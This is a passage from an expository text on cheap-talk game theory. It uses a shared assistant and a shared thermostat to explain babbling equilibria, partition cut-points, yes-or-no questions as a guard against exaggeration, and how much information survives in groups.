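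These limits apply when messages always arrive as sent. Blume and colleagues found that a small chance of garbled messages can help both sides. In their example, the bias is 1/10 and one message in 126 is replaced by a random one. The speaker can then use three intervals instead of two, and the listener's expected loss falls from 37/1200 to 36/1200. Speakers in the lowest interval, from 0 to 0.04, pick at random from almost the whole range of possible messages, so a garbled message looks like one of theirs. The listener allows for this by choosing 0.1 after such a message instead of the interval's midpoint, 0.02. That is closer to what a speaker with an upward bias wants, so the speaker loses less by claiming a low θ. For biases between 1/4 and 1/2, where messages without noise reveal nothing, any amount of noise makes some communication possible. The improvement in the example is small,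 though, and depends on speakers coding their messages in a rather unnatural way.

### Results that hold more generally

Crawford and Sobel proved that, under standard assumptions, every equilibrium has the partition form. However elaborate the messages are, the speaker in effect reports only which interval θ is in. Their main results do not require squared losses or a uniform distribution.

Wolitzky's proof uses the outcomes that the speaker can bring about. For any two outcomes that occur in equilibrium, some type must be indifferent between them, with lower types preferring the lower outcome and higher types the higher one. The listener therefore chooses the lower outcome only for types below the indifferent one, so that outcome cannot be above the indifferent type's θ. With squared losses, the indifferent type's ideal, θ + b, lies halfway between the two outcomes. The higher outcome must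 then be at least θ + 2b, so the two are at least 2b apart, or 0.1 for a bias of 0.05. Only a limited number of outcomes that far apart can fit on the scale.

Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that partition equilibria exist. They gave a counterexample to the faulty reasoning and a correct proof of the theorem, which still holds.

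Crawford and Sobel also showed, under further assumptions, that before the speaker learns θ, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. The listener makes better decisions with more information. The speaker benefits too, because the listener's choices are correct on average in every equilibrium, so the speaker cannot raise the average outcome and can only affect how closely it follows θ. With squared losses, the speaker's expected loss is the residual variance plus b². For the flatmate, this is 0.086 with no information, 0.026 with two intervals and 0.018 with three. If the flatmate had to be honest, it would be 0.0025.

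Once the speaker knows θ, they may prefer a less informative equilibrium. A flatmate with θ = 0.45 wants a setting of 0.5, which is what an uninformed assistant would choose. In the three-interval equilibrium, the same flatmate gets 0.3. This example doesn't show which equilibrium people would actually reach.

The listener's expected payoff also rises as the two sides' preferences become more similar, provided they play the equilibrium with the most intervals. In the heating example, halving the price of heat would halve the bias to 0.025. The flatmate could then use four intervals and would reveal about 90 percent of the variance, even though no one's tastes would have changed.

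### How a known bias differs from exaggeration

For a shared assistant, b represents a bias known to everyone: a user always wants more than is best for the group. The user might be a department that asks for staff from a common budget, or a team that asks for computing time that others pay for. The assistant can take a modest request from such a user fairly literally, but it learns much less from a large request about how much the user needs.

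The assistant has to know the speaker's bias to interpret reports this way. Blume and colleagues mention Morgan and Stocken's (2003) version of the model, in which the listener is unsure of the speaker's bias. In some equilibria of that version, speakers whose interests match the listener's can reveal low values of θ exactly.

Exaggeration in a group follows a different pattern because averaging pulls the expected setting toward the middle. The gap between what a person wants and what they can expect therefore depends on their type and changes direction at 0.5. Blume and colleagues point out that Crawford and Sobel's assumptions exclude this case.

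The gap between what the sender wants and what the receiver would choose affects how many distinct messages an equilibrium can have. In *Pricing for Information Revelation in Demand Response* (2026), this gap changes linearly with the sender's type. If it has the same sign for every type, an equilibrium can have only a limited number of messages. If low types want less than the receiver would choose and high types want more, there are equilibria with any finite number of messages, and even with infinitely many.

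Speakers may not be fully honest even when the number of possible reports is unlimited. Dickhaut and colleagues study a speaker who wants 1.03 times θ, so the two sides agree at zero and differ by 0.03 at the top of the scale. The number of intervals can grow without limit, but the additional ones cluster near zero. The highest cut never rises above about 0.708, so all speakers above that point send the same report. When people exaggerate in both directions, the short intervals are around the middle of the scale instead, and the assistant learns least about the people at the two ends.

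If the assistant asks whether θ is above or below 0.5, a flatmate with a fixed bias of 0.05 answers falsely whenever θ is between 0.45 and 0.5. When the distortion comes from averaging instead, the person at 0.5 has no reason to lean either way, and people on both sides answer truthfully. Kawamura accordingly finds that yes-or-no questions are a robust way to communicate when exaggeration is the main problem.

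## When reports carry no information

In Crawford and Sobel's model, a speaker whose bias is 1/4 or more cannot convey anything. A speaker with a smaller bias can, but communication may still fail because babbling is an equilibrium at every level of bias. An assistant that learns nothing from people's reports may therefore be in a situation where babbling is the only equilibrium, and nothing will improve until people's incentives change. Or an informative equilibrium may exist too, and the people and the assistant only have to coordinate on it.

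### Why babbling is always an equilibrium

The argument that babbling is an equilibrium with a single thermostat user works in every cheap-talk game. If reports do not depend on types, the assistant's best choice after any report is the one it would have made without hearing from anybody. If it makes that choice after every report, including words people never normally use, no one can change the outcome by changing their report. Reports affect people's payoffs only through the outcome, so no one gains by changing theirs.

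The proof requires no assumptions about what anyone wants, so it covers every case from perfect agreement to complete conflict. It also holds for any number of people, and an assistant can ignore some of them while listening to the rest. Adding a second person therefore does not guarantee better information. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) points out that any outcome possible with one sender remains possible with two, because the second may babble.

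### When everyone says "urgent"

Babbling is the only equilibrium in one common situation, when people compete for a shared assistant's time. Suppose an assistant has ten hours to divide between two colleagues. Each has a task that is equally likely to be urgent or routine, and only that colleague knows which. Help lasting h hours is worth √h to someone with a routine task and 2√h to someone with an urgent one. The assistant wants to maximize the sum of these values. If it knew which tasks were urgent, it would split the time equally between two tasks of the same kind, and otherwise give eight hours to the urgent task and two to the routine one.

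If the assistant believes what it hears, a colleague with a routine task gets these hours:

| The other colleague reports | Hours after reporting "routine" | Hours after reporting "urgent" |
|---|---|---|
| "routine" | 5 | 8 |
| "urgent" | 2 | 5 |

Claiming urgency gets a colleague three more hours, whatever the other colleague reports. The incentive remains even if the assistant discounts such claims. If half of the people with routine tasks claim urgency, a third of the "urgent" reports are false. Saying "urgent" when the other colleague says "routine" then gets about 7.4 hours instead of 8, which is still better than 5, so the remaining honest people switch as well. Once everybody says "urgent", the assistant can't tell from the reports whose task is urgent, and each colleague gets five hours.

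No other code would work better. The two types differ in how much they value an extra hour, but both want it. Suppose in some equilibrium two reports led the assistant to different estimates of how urgent a task was. The report that led to the higher estimate would get a colleague more hours whatever the other colleague said, so both types would send only that one. All reports used in equilibrium must therefore lead to the same estimate, which is the prior.

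Half the time, one task is urgent and the other is routine. The equal split is then worth 6.71 in total instead of 7.07, a loss of about 5 percent. If urgent tasks counted ten times as much as routine ones, the loss in these cases would be 23 percent. Before they know their tasks, both colleagues would prefer that everyone had to be honest, as the flatmates would.

*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves a similar result for a model in which one side tries to reassure the other. Every type of sender wants the receiver to cooperate more, so free messages are uninformative in every stationary equilibrium. Even an arbitrarily small cost makes some communication possible if it affects some types more than others.

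Even so, a person who wants more time whatever their type can sometimes convey information. Wolitzky presents an example by Lipnowski and Ravid, restated here in hours. A task needs either one hour or two, with equal probability, and the person with the task wants as many hours as possible. The assistant gains 1/3 if it gives the right number, loses 1 if it gives the wrong one, and gets 0 if it gives none. It is willing to give time only if it is at least 75 percent sure of the right number, so without information it gives none.

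In the informative equilibrium, everyone with a two-hour task asks for two hours, and so does a third of the people with one-hour tasks. The assistant is then exactly 75 percent sure that a request for two hours is honest, and it is indifferent between granting and refusing it. It grants half of the requests for two hours and all of the requests for one hour. Either request therefore yields one hour on average, so people are indifferent between them.

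This equilibrium depends on people being exactly indifferent. Barton (2025), in *Robust Communication*, shows that such communication is fragile if speakers have small private differences in what they want, although slight differences that depend on the facts can make it robust. The colleagues with ten hours to share cannot rely on this equilibrium, because a higher estimate of urgency always gets a colleague more time.

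### When interests are opposed

In the urgency example, the assistant wants to help both colleagues, but reports fail because the colleagues compete with each other. Reports also fail when the speaker and the listener are direct opponents. Suppose an assistant has time to check only one of two expense claims. One contains an error, and the person who filed both wants the assistant to miss it. Whatever one side gains, the other loses, so this is a zero-sum game.

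In a zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives both sides the same payoffs as babbling. The assistant can always ignore the report, so it never gets less than its babbling payoff. The person can always send a random report, which makes the assistant's choice unrelated to the facts, so the assistant never gets more than that payoff. In the example, the assistant finds the error half the time in every equilibrium.

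Few users have interests completely opposed to their assistant's. For partial conflict, *When Can Communication Be Informative?* (Kamada and Siththaranjan, 2025) gives a condition that applies when the listener has only two options, such as doing a task now or later. Reports can be informative only if both sides prefer "now" in at least one case and both prefer "later" in at least one other. If everyone always wants their task done now, their reports can't be informative, whatever the payoffs.

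The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose a task is equally likely to be urgent, routine or waiting for data. Both sides want an urgent task done now and a waiting task done later, but the person wants a routine task done now and the assistant would rather do it later. People with urgent or routine tasks will all say "now", so the assistant should comply only if it gains at least as much from doing an urgent task now as it loses from doing a routine one now. Otherwise it does everything later, and babbling is the only equilibrium. If the two sides agree in every case, an informative equilibrium always exists.

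With three options, information can get through even if the two sides rank the options in exactly opposite order in every case. Kamada and Siththaranjan prove this with the following game, where the speaker's payoff comes first and the listener's second:

| Case | Probability | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 0, 4 | 1, 1 | 4, 0 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 4, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 4 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 4, 0 |

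The two sides disagree about left and right but share an interest in when to compromise. A coin toss between left and right is worth 2 to each in every case. The middle option is worse than the coin toss for both in case 1 and better for both in case 3. The speaker can therefore say "toss a coin" in case 1, "middle" in case 3, and either one with equal probability in case 2, where the speaker gets 2 from either.

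The listener does best to follow this advice. After "toss a coin", cases 1 and 2 are equally likely, so left and right are each worth 2 to the listener and the middle only 1.5. After "middle", the middle option is worth 2.5 and the others 2. On average, both sides get 2.25, compared with 2 under babbling. (The draft prints 2.75, but the payoffs in its table give 2.25.)

Kamada and Siththaranjan prove that when the rankings are exactly opposed, the speaker in such an equilibrium never reveals any case for certain, and the listener has to randomize after at least one report. If there are only two possible cases, the listener can do no better than under babbling.

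### What a little common interest restores

People who compete for an assistant's time often work for the same organization, and may care whether the time goes to the better project. In *Competitive Cheap Talk*, Li, Rantakari and Yang (2014) study two people who each have one project, and a decision-maker, who could be an assistant, who must choose exactly one of the two. Each project's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the other, and only its owner knows it. The decision-maker and both owners get the value of the chosen project. The owner of that project also gets a fixed bonus, which is that person's bias.

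When the two people have biases of 0.1 and 0.21, the best equilibrium for the assistant is one where it ignores the more biased person, whose project is worth 0.5 on average. The less biased person gets their own project's value plus 0.1 if it is chosen, and expects 0.5 if the other project is chosen, so they recommend their own only if it is worth more than 0.4. The assistant follows the recommendation, and the chosen project is worth 0.62 on average, compared with 0.5 if the assistant had no information and 0.667 if it knew both values. A person with a poor project gives it up because they would also lose if it displaced a better one, whereas nobody in the urgency example would admit to having a routine task.

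If the larger bias is only 0.16, the second person can say something useful too. The equilibrium that is best for the assistant then has four reports:

| Report | Value of the person's project | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Second person: "poor" | 0 to 0.053 | 0.027 |
| First person: "modest" | 0 to 0.427 | 0.213 |
| Second person: "good" | 0.053 to 1 | 0.527 |
| First person: "strong" | 0.427 to 1 | 0.713 |

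The assistant chooses the project with the higher average. If one person had two reports next to each other in the ranking, both would always lead to the same choice and could count as one report. The two people's useful reports therefore alternate in the ranking, so one person can have at most one more than the other.

Each person's cut depends only on the cases where their report changes which project wins. If the second person says "poor", the first person's project wins whatever the first person says. The first person's choice between "modest" and "strong" therefore matters only if the second says "good", which means a project worth 0.527 on average. The first person is indifferent when their own project is worth 0.1 less, so their cut is at 0.427. The second person's choice matters only when the first says "modest", which means a project worth 0.213 on average. The second person is indifferent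 when their own project is worth 0.16 less, so their cut is at 0.053.

"Strong" wins whatever the second person says. Li and colleagues call this the sure option, and prove that the less biased person always has it in the assistant's best equilibrium. That person's project is chosen about 60 percent of the time in this example, although the two projects are equally good on average. The assistant would do just as well by letting the less biased person decide after hearing the other's report. If the more biased person had the sure option instead, the average value would fall from 0.627 to 0.624, so it makes little difference here which person has it.

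When one person's bias falls, both people can convey more, because each has more to lose by beating a project that is credibly good. If all have the same bias, each also conveys more as the number of competitors grows, because an exaggerated claim becomes more likely to displace a better project.

People can also hold back from promoting a project because they may have a better one later. In Schmidbauer (2016), *Multi-period competitive cheap talk with very biased experts*, each expert gains only if the decision-maker adopts their project, and all experts draw new projects each period until one is adopted. Informative equilibria may exist because an expert with a mediocre project may prefer to wait for a better one. The more the experts value the future, the more informative their reports are.

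### Which equilibrium to expect

When informative equilibria exist alongside babbling, economists usually assume that people will reach the most informative one. They usually argue that in Crawford and Sobel's main example, both sides prefer that equilibrium before the speaker learns their type. But people choose their reports after learning their type, and a flatmate who wants a medium setting would rather the assistant learned nothing.

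In other games, the argument can fail even before anyone learns their type. The two people with competing projects may disagree about which equilibrium is best, since each wants the sure option. Kamada and Siththaranjan show that the speaker never does worse in an informative equilibrium than in the worst babbling one if the listener has only two options, but can do worse if the listener has three. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025) discusses an example by Joseph Farrell in which full revelation is an equilibrium but babbling is more appealing.

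Game theorists often discard equilibria that depend on odd beliefs about unexpected messages. This doesn't rule out babbling in cheap-talk games, because people can babble by choosing at random among all available messages, so that no message is unexpected. Farrell proposed a stricter test based on new messages of the form "my type is in this set". If exactly the types in the set would gain from being believed, the listener should believe the message, and the original equilibrium fails. But when Crawford and Sobel's main example has more than one equilibrium, all of them fail this test.

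Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, proposed a milder test. An equilibrium passes if the lowest type does at least as well in it as they would if the listener knew their type. The idea is that when speakers are biased upward, people have little reason to doubt someone who claims to be the lowest type. In the heating example, where the bias is 0.05, a flatmate with θ = 0 wants a setting of 0.05:

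| What the assistant learns | Setting for θ = 0 | Flatmate's loss |
|---|---|---|
| The flatmate's exact type | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.2025 |
| One of two intervals | 0.2 | 0.0225 |
| One of three intervals | 0.067 | 0.0003 |

Only the equilibrium with three intervals passes the test. In this example, an equilibrium passes if its lowest interval is no longer than 4b. Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it, so if the lowest interval were longer than 4b, there would be room to add another below it. The test therefore always selects the equilibrium with the most intervals.

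Chen and colleagues support the test by adding to the game a small chance that the speaker is always honest and a small chance that the listener takes every report at face value. As these chances shrink to zero, equilibria in which higher types never send lower reports approach equilibria that pass the test. A small penalty for lying has a similar effect, and *Private Languages* (2026) finds that reports can stay informative even as the penalty shrinks to zero.

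The test cannot select an informative equilibrium for the colleagues who both say "urgent", because their game has none. It also requires a lowest type that others would not want to imitate, and Chen and colleagues leave open how to extend it to games without an obvious type of this kind. This problem arises when an assistant averages people's wishes, because people with low ideals want their ideals to seem even lower.

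A shared language may be enough to end babbling. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) assume in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* that messages have a natural order, that higher types never send lower messages, and that listeners never respond to a higher message with a lower action. Suppose the flatmate can say "low", "medium" or "high" and always says "medium". Under these assumptions, the assistant would attribute an unexpected "low" to type 0 and an unexpected "high" to type 1. It would choose a setting of 0 after "low", 0.5 after "medium" and 1 after "high". A flatmate with θ below 0.2 would then do better to say "low", and one with θ above 0.7 would do better to say "high".

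If both sides keep adjusting to each other, the cuts move to 0.133 and 0.467, their values in the three-interval equilibrium. Gordon and colleagues prove that this adjustment leads to the most informative equilibrium from any starting point, under the same regularity condition that Crawford and Sobel used to rank equilibria. If more words are available than the equilibrium needs, people end up using only the highest ones. A flatmate with ten words for warmth would use only the top three, and would sound exaggerated even though the assistant understood them correctly.

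Real people may not adjust in this way. *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016) describes a laboratory experiment in which two competing senders reported to a receiver. The senders exaggerated more over time, and communication broke down.

Finding the best equilibrium can also be hard for a computer. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies games with one sender and finite lists of possible facts and actions. Babbling is trivial to find, but finding or even approximating the best equilibrium for the sender, or for both sides together, is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm works in every case unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. Deciding whether the receiver can do better than babbling is also NP-hard, so the designer of an assistant may have no quick way to tell whether asking people is worthwhile.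 Fast algorithms do find the sender's best equilibrium when the receiver has only two actions, such as doing a task now or later, or when the number of possible facts is fixed, however many actions there are.

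## How much information survives when the assistant averages

When an assistant averages several people's wishes, a few lines of algebra give the most informative equilibrium of the cheap-talk game, which can be hard to find in other games. However large the group, this equilibrium reveals at least three quarters of the variance in each person's ideal, and a single yes-or-no question reveals exactly three quarters. Kawamura solved the model in 2008 and published a later version in the *Economic Journal* in 2011.

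### Where the cuts fall

In the shared thermostat example, suppose n people have independent ideal settings, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. They cannot all honestly report their exact ideals, but each can truthfully say which interval contains their ideal if the intervals have the right lengths.

To keep the algebra simple, we measure positions from the middle of the scale, so an ideal of 0.7 has position 0.2 and an ideal of 0.4 has position −0.1. If the assistant estimates someone's position as d, that person expects the setting to be at d/n.

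Now take three neighboring cuts at positions d₁, d₂ and d₃. A person exactly at d₂ can report either of the two intervals that meet there. The assistant's estimate is the midpoint of the reported interval, so the expected setting is (d₁ + d₂)/(2n) after one report and (d₂ + d₃)/(2n) after the other. The person is indifferent if d₂ is halfway between the two:

(d₁ + 2d₂ + d₃)/(4n) = d₂, which gives d₁ + d₃ = (4n − 2)d₂.

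This boundary equation determines every cut. Each interval is longer than the next one toward the middle by 4(n − 1) times the distance from the middle to the cut between them. In Crawford and Sobel's game, the difference was always 4b. Here (n − 1)d replaces b, because a person at position d wants the assistant to believe they are at nd, which is (n − 1)d further out. People near the middle have little reason to exaggerate, so the intervals there can be short.

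To find the finest partition, we look for cuts whose distances from the middle shrink by the same factor r at each step. The boundary equation then becomes 1 + r² = (4n − 2)r. Its solution below 1 is

r = (√n − √(n − 1))².

The ends of the scale are 1/2 away from the middle, so the cuts lie at 1/2 ± rʲ/2 for j = 1, 2, 3, … For two flatmates, r is about 0.172. The outermost cuts are at 0.414 and 0.586, the next two are at 0.485 and 0.515, and infinitely many more follow, getting closer and closer to 0.5.

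There are infinitely many intervals, but most people's ideals fall in the two outermost ones. With two flatmates, 83 percent do. A flatmate who wants 0.6 sends the same report as one who wants 1, and both expect a setting of about 0.65.

| People | Outermost cuts | People in the two outermost intervals | Share of variance revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none needed | – | 100% |
| 2 | 0.414 and 0.586 | 83% | 86% |
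| 3 | 0.449 and 0.551 | 90% | 82% |
| 6 | 0.477 and 0.523 | 95% | 78% |
| 10 | 0.487 and 0.513 | 97% | 77% |
| 100 | 0.499 and 0.501 | 99.7% | 75% |

The game also has equilibria with any smaller number of intervals. Kawamura proves that before people learn their ideals, they and the assistant all prefer equilibria with more intervals.

### The share of variance revealed

Kawamura plots the expected payoffs and does not give a formula for the last column of the table, but we can derive one from the cuts. On each side of the middle, the intervals have lengths (1 − r)/2, r(1 − r)/2, r²(1 − r)/2 and so on. An interval of length ℓ adds ℓ³/12 to the residual variance. Adding up both sides and dividing by the prior variance, 1/12, gives the share that stays hidden:

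(1 − r)²/(4(1 + r + r²)).

Since 1 + r² = (4n − 2)r, the numerator equals (4n − 4)r and the denominator equals 4(4n − 1)r. The hidden share is therefore (n − 1)/(4n − 1), and the share of variance revealed is

3n/(4n − 1).

This is 100 percent for one person, 6/7 for two and 9/11 for three, and it approaches 75 percent as the group grows.

We can check the formula against a model of a company with two divisions. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, studied a headquarters that makes one decision for each division. Each decision should suit local conditions, which only that division's manager knows, but the two decisions should also be close to each other. Because headquarters compromises, each manager would like it to believe that local conditions are further from the average than they are, by β times the true distance. In the best equilibrium,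 the share of variance that stays hidden is β/(3 + 4β). A person who shares a thermostat with n − 1 others would like the assistant to place them n times as far from the average as they are, so β = n − 1 and the hidden share is (n − 1)/(4n − 1), the same as before.

The company model also covers cases between one shared thermostat and two separate ones. Suppose each flatmate has a thermostat, but heat leaks between the rooms and both dislike the draft. Each flatmate's loss is the squared distance between their room's temperature and their ideal, plus δ times the squared difference between the two rooms' temperatures. If they care only about their own losses, β = δ/(1 + δ). They can be fully honest when δ is zero, and their reports reveal 90 percent of the variance when δ is 1. As δ grows without limit, the share falls to 86 percent, because the rooms must then have the same temperature.

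The flatmates also reveal more if they care about each other's losses. If they share one setting and each gives the other's loss a third as much weight as their own, β falls from 1 to 1/2 and the share of information revealed rises from 86 to 90 percent. If they weight both losses equally, the game becomes one with a shared payoff, and they can be fully honest.

Alonso and colleagues also compared having headquarters make the decisions with letting the managers talk to each other and then each make their own. They found that letting the managers decide works better whenever they put less than about 61 percent of the weight on their own division, however important coordination is. Such managers coordinate well without headquarters, and each acts on exact knowledge of local conditions that headquarters would learn only roughly.

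### What the hidden part costs

The share of variance revealed equals the share of the possible welfare gain that the group gets. The part of the summed loss that depends on the setting falls in proportion to the variance revealed, from an average of 1/12 if the assistant learns nothing to zero if it learns everything. The rest comes from the spread of people's ideals and averages (n − 1)/12 whatever the assistant does. For two flatmates, the expected summed loss is 0.167 without reports, 0.095 in the finest equilibrium and 0.083 with full honesty, so the finest equilibrium achieves 6/7 of the possible improvement.

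Even a single flatmate would give up the freedom to exaggerate if they could do so before learning the facts. Munif, Varma and Lasaulce (2026), in *Strategic Gaussian Signaling under Linear Sensitivity Mismatch*, consider a speaker who commits to a reporting policy at that stage and wants the listener's estimate to equal *a* times the truth. The speaker's expected loss is a constant plus (1 − 2*a*) times the average squared estimate. If *a* is above 1/2, the speaker wants the estimates to vary as much as possible, so reveals everything. If *a* is below 1/2, the speaker reveals nothing.

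With a shared thermostat, a equals n, which is always above 1/2. A person who could commit to a way of reporting before learning their ideal would therefore choose full honesty, whatever the others did. The assistant loses information because people report after they know what they want and cannot prove they are keeping an earlier promise.

### Why yes-or-no questions resist exaggeration

Suppose the assistant asks only whether each person's ideal is above 0.5. It takes "yes" to mean 0.75 and "no" to mean 0.25, the midpoints of the two halves. Each person in a group of ten then expects a setting of 0.525 if they answer "yes" and 0.475 if they answer "no".

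Someone who wants 0.51 misses their ideal by 0.015 if they say "yes" and by 0.035 if they say "no", so they tell the truth. Someone who wants 0.9 would like to push the setting much higher, but "yes" is the strongest answer available. With n people, the expected setting is 1/(4n) above the middle after a "yes" and 1/(4n) below it after a "no", so everyone above the middle prefers "yes" and everyone below it prefers "no". A larger group brings the two settings closer together but doesn't change which one each person prefers.

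People exaggerate by overstating how strongly they feel, but a yes-or-no question about which side they are on leaves no room for that. They can lie only by claiming to be on the other side, which would move the setting away from what they want. The assistant learns which half of the scale a person's preference is in, and because variance is proportional to the square of the length, a quarter of the variance remains. The answer therefore reveals 75 percent of the variance for every group size n. The finest equilibrium reveals 11 percentage points more in a group of two, but only 2 more in a group of ten.

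The assistant also does not need to adjust for group size, because "yes" means 0.75 on average in both a household of two and a poll of a million. Kawamura cites YouTube, which replaced five-star video ratings with "like" and "dislike", as a system that withstands exaggeration however many people use it.

People end up answering whether they want more than the expected average, whatever number the question contains. Suppose the assistant asks a group of ten whether they want more than 0.7, and believes the answers. It would take "yes" to mean 0.85 and "no" to mean 0.35, so a person would expect a setting of 0.535 after saying "yes" and 0.485 after saying "no". Everyone who wants more than 0.51, the midpoint, would then say "yes". As the assistant adjusts how it reads the answers and people respond, the cutoff moves to 0.5. An assistant that takes the number in the question literally will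 therefore misread the answers.

### A questionnaire with five answers

Many surveys offer five answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". With a single respondent, five equal intervals form an equilibrium, and each answer covers a fifth of the scale. With more people, the boundary equation shifts the cuts toward the middle. Kawamura gives the first cut as

(8n² − 8n + 1)/(16n² − 12n + 1),

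and the last cut is the same distance from the other end. The shares of people who give each kind of answer are then:

| People | "Strongly" agree or disagree | Agree or disagree | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 83% | 15% | 2% |
| 10 | 97% | 2.6% | 0.07% |

Most of this shift occurs even if the assistant naively takes the five answers to mean 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. In a group of ten, people want the assistant to place them ten times as far from 0.5 as their ideals are, so the 94 percent whose ideals are more than 0.03 from 0.5 pick an extreme answer. Once the assistant adjusts its reading and people adjust their answers in turn, the share rises to 97 percent.

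In this equilibrium, an assistant serving ten people should take "strongly agree" to mean 0.757 and "agree" to mean 0.507. That gap is far larger than the one between "agree" and "neutral", so equally spaced scores of 1 to 5 would misrepresent what people mean. Mild answers are rare but precise. Someone who answers "agree" is almost certainly within 0.014 of the middle, while someone who answers "strongly agree" could want anything from 0.513 to 1.

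Offering more than five answer choices would add almost no information. For two people, five choices reveal 85.66 percent of the variance and infinitely many reveal 85.71 percent. For ten people, the difference is even smaller. Kawamura suggests this may be one reason questionnaires seldom offer more than five choices. With many respondents, it can make sense to ignore intensity and count how many people agree.

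### When someone also has a known bias

So far we have assumed that an assistant serving only one person would give that person exactly what they want. Now suppose one of the people has a bias b, and so wants θ + b, while the assistant counts only θ. Kawamura's example is a scientist on a policy committee who receives donations from a maker of low-emission cars and is therefore known to favor strict rules.

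The bias pulls every report upward, while averaging gives people with low ideals a reason to understate them. For such people the two incentives partly cancel. They cancel completely at an ideal of

1/2 − bn/(n − 1),

which Kawamura calls the agreement type. In a group of six, someone with a bias of 0.15 has no reason to misreport if their θ is 0.32. The short intervals now cluster around that point instead of the middle, with cuts at 0.305 and 0.351 on either side and infinitely many more between them.

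A yes-or-no equilibrium exists as long as b is below 1/2 − 1/(4n), with its cut at 1/2 − 2bn/(2n − 1). For one person the limit is 1/4, as in Crawford and Sobel's game. It rises to 0.375 for two people and 0.475 for ten, so a person too biased to tell the assistant anything alone may be able to convey something as part of a group. The boundary equation gives these shares of variance revealed by the biased person in the most informative equilibrium:

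| Bias b | Alone | One of two people | One of six people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 86% | 78% |
| 0.05 | 81% | 84% | 77% |
| 0.15 | 48% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.30 | 0% | 27% | 44% |
| 0.42 | 0% | 0% | 12% |

Even a flatmate with a small bias of 0.05 reveals slightly more when a second person shares the thermostat. At a bias of 0.42 in a group of six, the agreement type lies outside the range of possible types, and the flatmate's message can reveal only whether their type is above or below 0.042.

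Kawamura concludes that a decision-maker who could treat everyone separately may do better to collect reports anonymously if people have large biases. Anonymity requires choosing the same action for everyone, which is less efficient, but the reports are more informative, and the decision-maker may learn enough from them to make up for the lost efficiency.

### Tastes that are not evenly spread

All these percentages assume that ideals are equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. If tastes are symmetric around the middle but not uniform, people still answer honestly when asked whether their ideal is above the middle. The share of variance their answers reveal is the square of people's average distance from the middle, divided by the variance. For uniform tastes this is (1/4)² divided by 1/12, or 75 percent. For normally distributed tastes it is about 64 percent. For a polarized group, where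 half want between 0 and 0.2 and the other half want between 0.8 and 1, it is 98 percent, because people on the same side of the middle have similar ideals.

Communication is less useful in groups where most people are moderate but a few want something extreme. In *Communication in the Shadow of Catastrophe*, Deimen and Szalay (2024) studied an expert who advises a decision-maker for whom change is costly. The decision-maker moves only a fraction of the way toward the expert's recommendation, which affects the expert's incentives in the same way that a weight of 1/n affects those of one person among n. They were motivated by disasters such as the Deepwater Horizon blowout, where BP did not change its drilling procedures as experts had suggested. They found that communication becomes less valuable as extreme cases become more likely, even if the variance stays the same.

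One of their examples is the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal. If we apply their model to a group of n people, with a fraction of 1/n, the finest equilibrium reveals n/(2n − 1) of the variance. This share is 67 percent for two people and 53 percent for ten, and it approaches the 50 percent that a yes-or-no answer would reveal for this distribution. The pattern is the same as with uniform tastes, but more of the variance comes from people with extreme wishes, whom the assistant cannot tell apart from the mildly dissatisfied.

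If tastes are lopsided, the cut is no longer at the middle. Suppose the probability of an ideal setting is highest at 0 and falls in a straight line to zero at 1, so the average ideal is 1/3. The honest cut is at about 0.35 in a group of two and approaches the average as the group grows. If the assistant asked a group of two about 0.5 instead, people with ideals between 0.35 and 0.5 would say they wanted more.

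Kawamura proves that a yes-or-no equilibrium exists for any smooth distribution that covers the whole scale, even if people's tastes are related. The proof also requires that hearing more "low" answers never raises the assistant's estimate of what the people in either interval want.

### Losses that are not squared

Because the model uses squared loss, the mean is the assistant's best choice, and people can ignore the uncertainty that comes from others' reports. If each person's loss is instead the distance between the setting and their ideal, an assistant that minimizes the sum will aim for a median. This creates different incentives, and the formula 3n/(4n − 1) does not hold.

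Yes-or-no reports depend much less on this assumption. Suppose tastes and the assistant's responses are symmetric around 0.5, and people dislike a setting that is too high as much as one that is too low by the same amount. Someone at 0.5 is then indifferent between the two answers, because the possible settings after "yes" mirror those after "no". People above 0.5 prefer "yes" as long as each further step away from their ideal hurts at least as much as the one before. This condition holds if their dissatisfaction is proportional to the distance from their ideal or to its square. It does not hold for someone who is equally unhappy with every setting beyond a certain distance, and who may therefore not care which answer they give.

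### Why poor reports matter less in large groups

Everyone exaggerates more in a larger group, but the assistant also needs each report less. We saw that full information lowers the expected summed loss by 1/12 compared with no information. This reduction is the same for any number of people n, so it comes to 1/(12n) per person. Full information would halve the expected summed loss for two flatmates but reduce it by only 1 percent for a hundred people.

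Reports improve the assistant's setting less in a large group because the assistant knows the distribution of tastes in advance. By the law of large numbers, the average ideal of a large group is close to 0.5, so the assistant can choose 0.5 without asking anyone. In a group of ten, the typical distance (the standard deviation) between the assistant's setting and the true average is 0.091 without reports, 0.046 with yes-or-no reports and 0.044 in the finest equilibrium. In a group of a hundred, it is 0.029 without reports.

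*Group size and common value public goods* (2026) reports an experiment on a related game. People exaggerated more often as groups grew, but communication still led to more efficient decisions in groups of every size.

### When nobody knows the population

An assistant usually consults thousands of people because it does not know what the population wants. Kawamura models this uncertainty by assuming that people's ideals are spread evenly over a range that nobody knows. The length of the range is equally likely to be anything up to 0.5. The range always includes 0.5, the middle of the scale, which is equally likely to be at any point within it. The assistant can then learn from reports about the population as well as about the people who send them.

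Full revelation fails here too, but Kawamura proves that honest yes-or-no answers about 0.5 are an equilibrium for any number of people. If a fraction s of a very large population says "high", the assistant's best setting is

1/2 + (2s − 1)/8.

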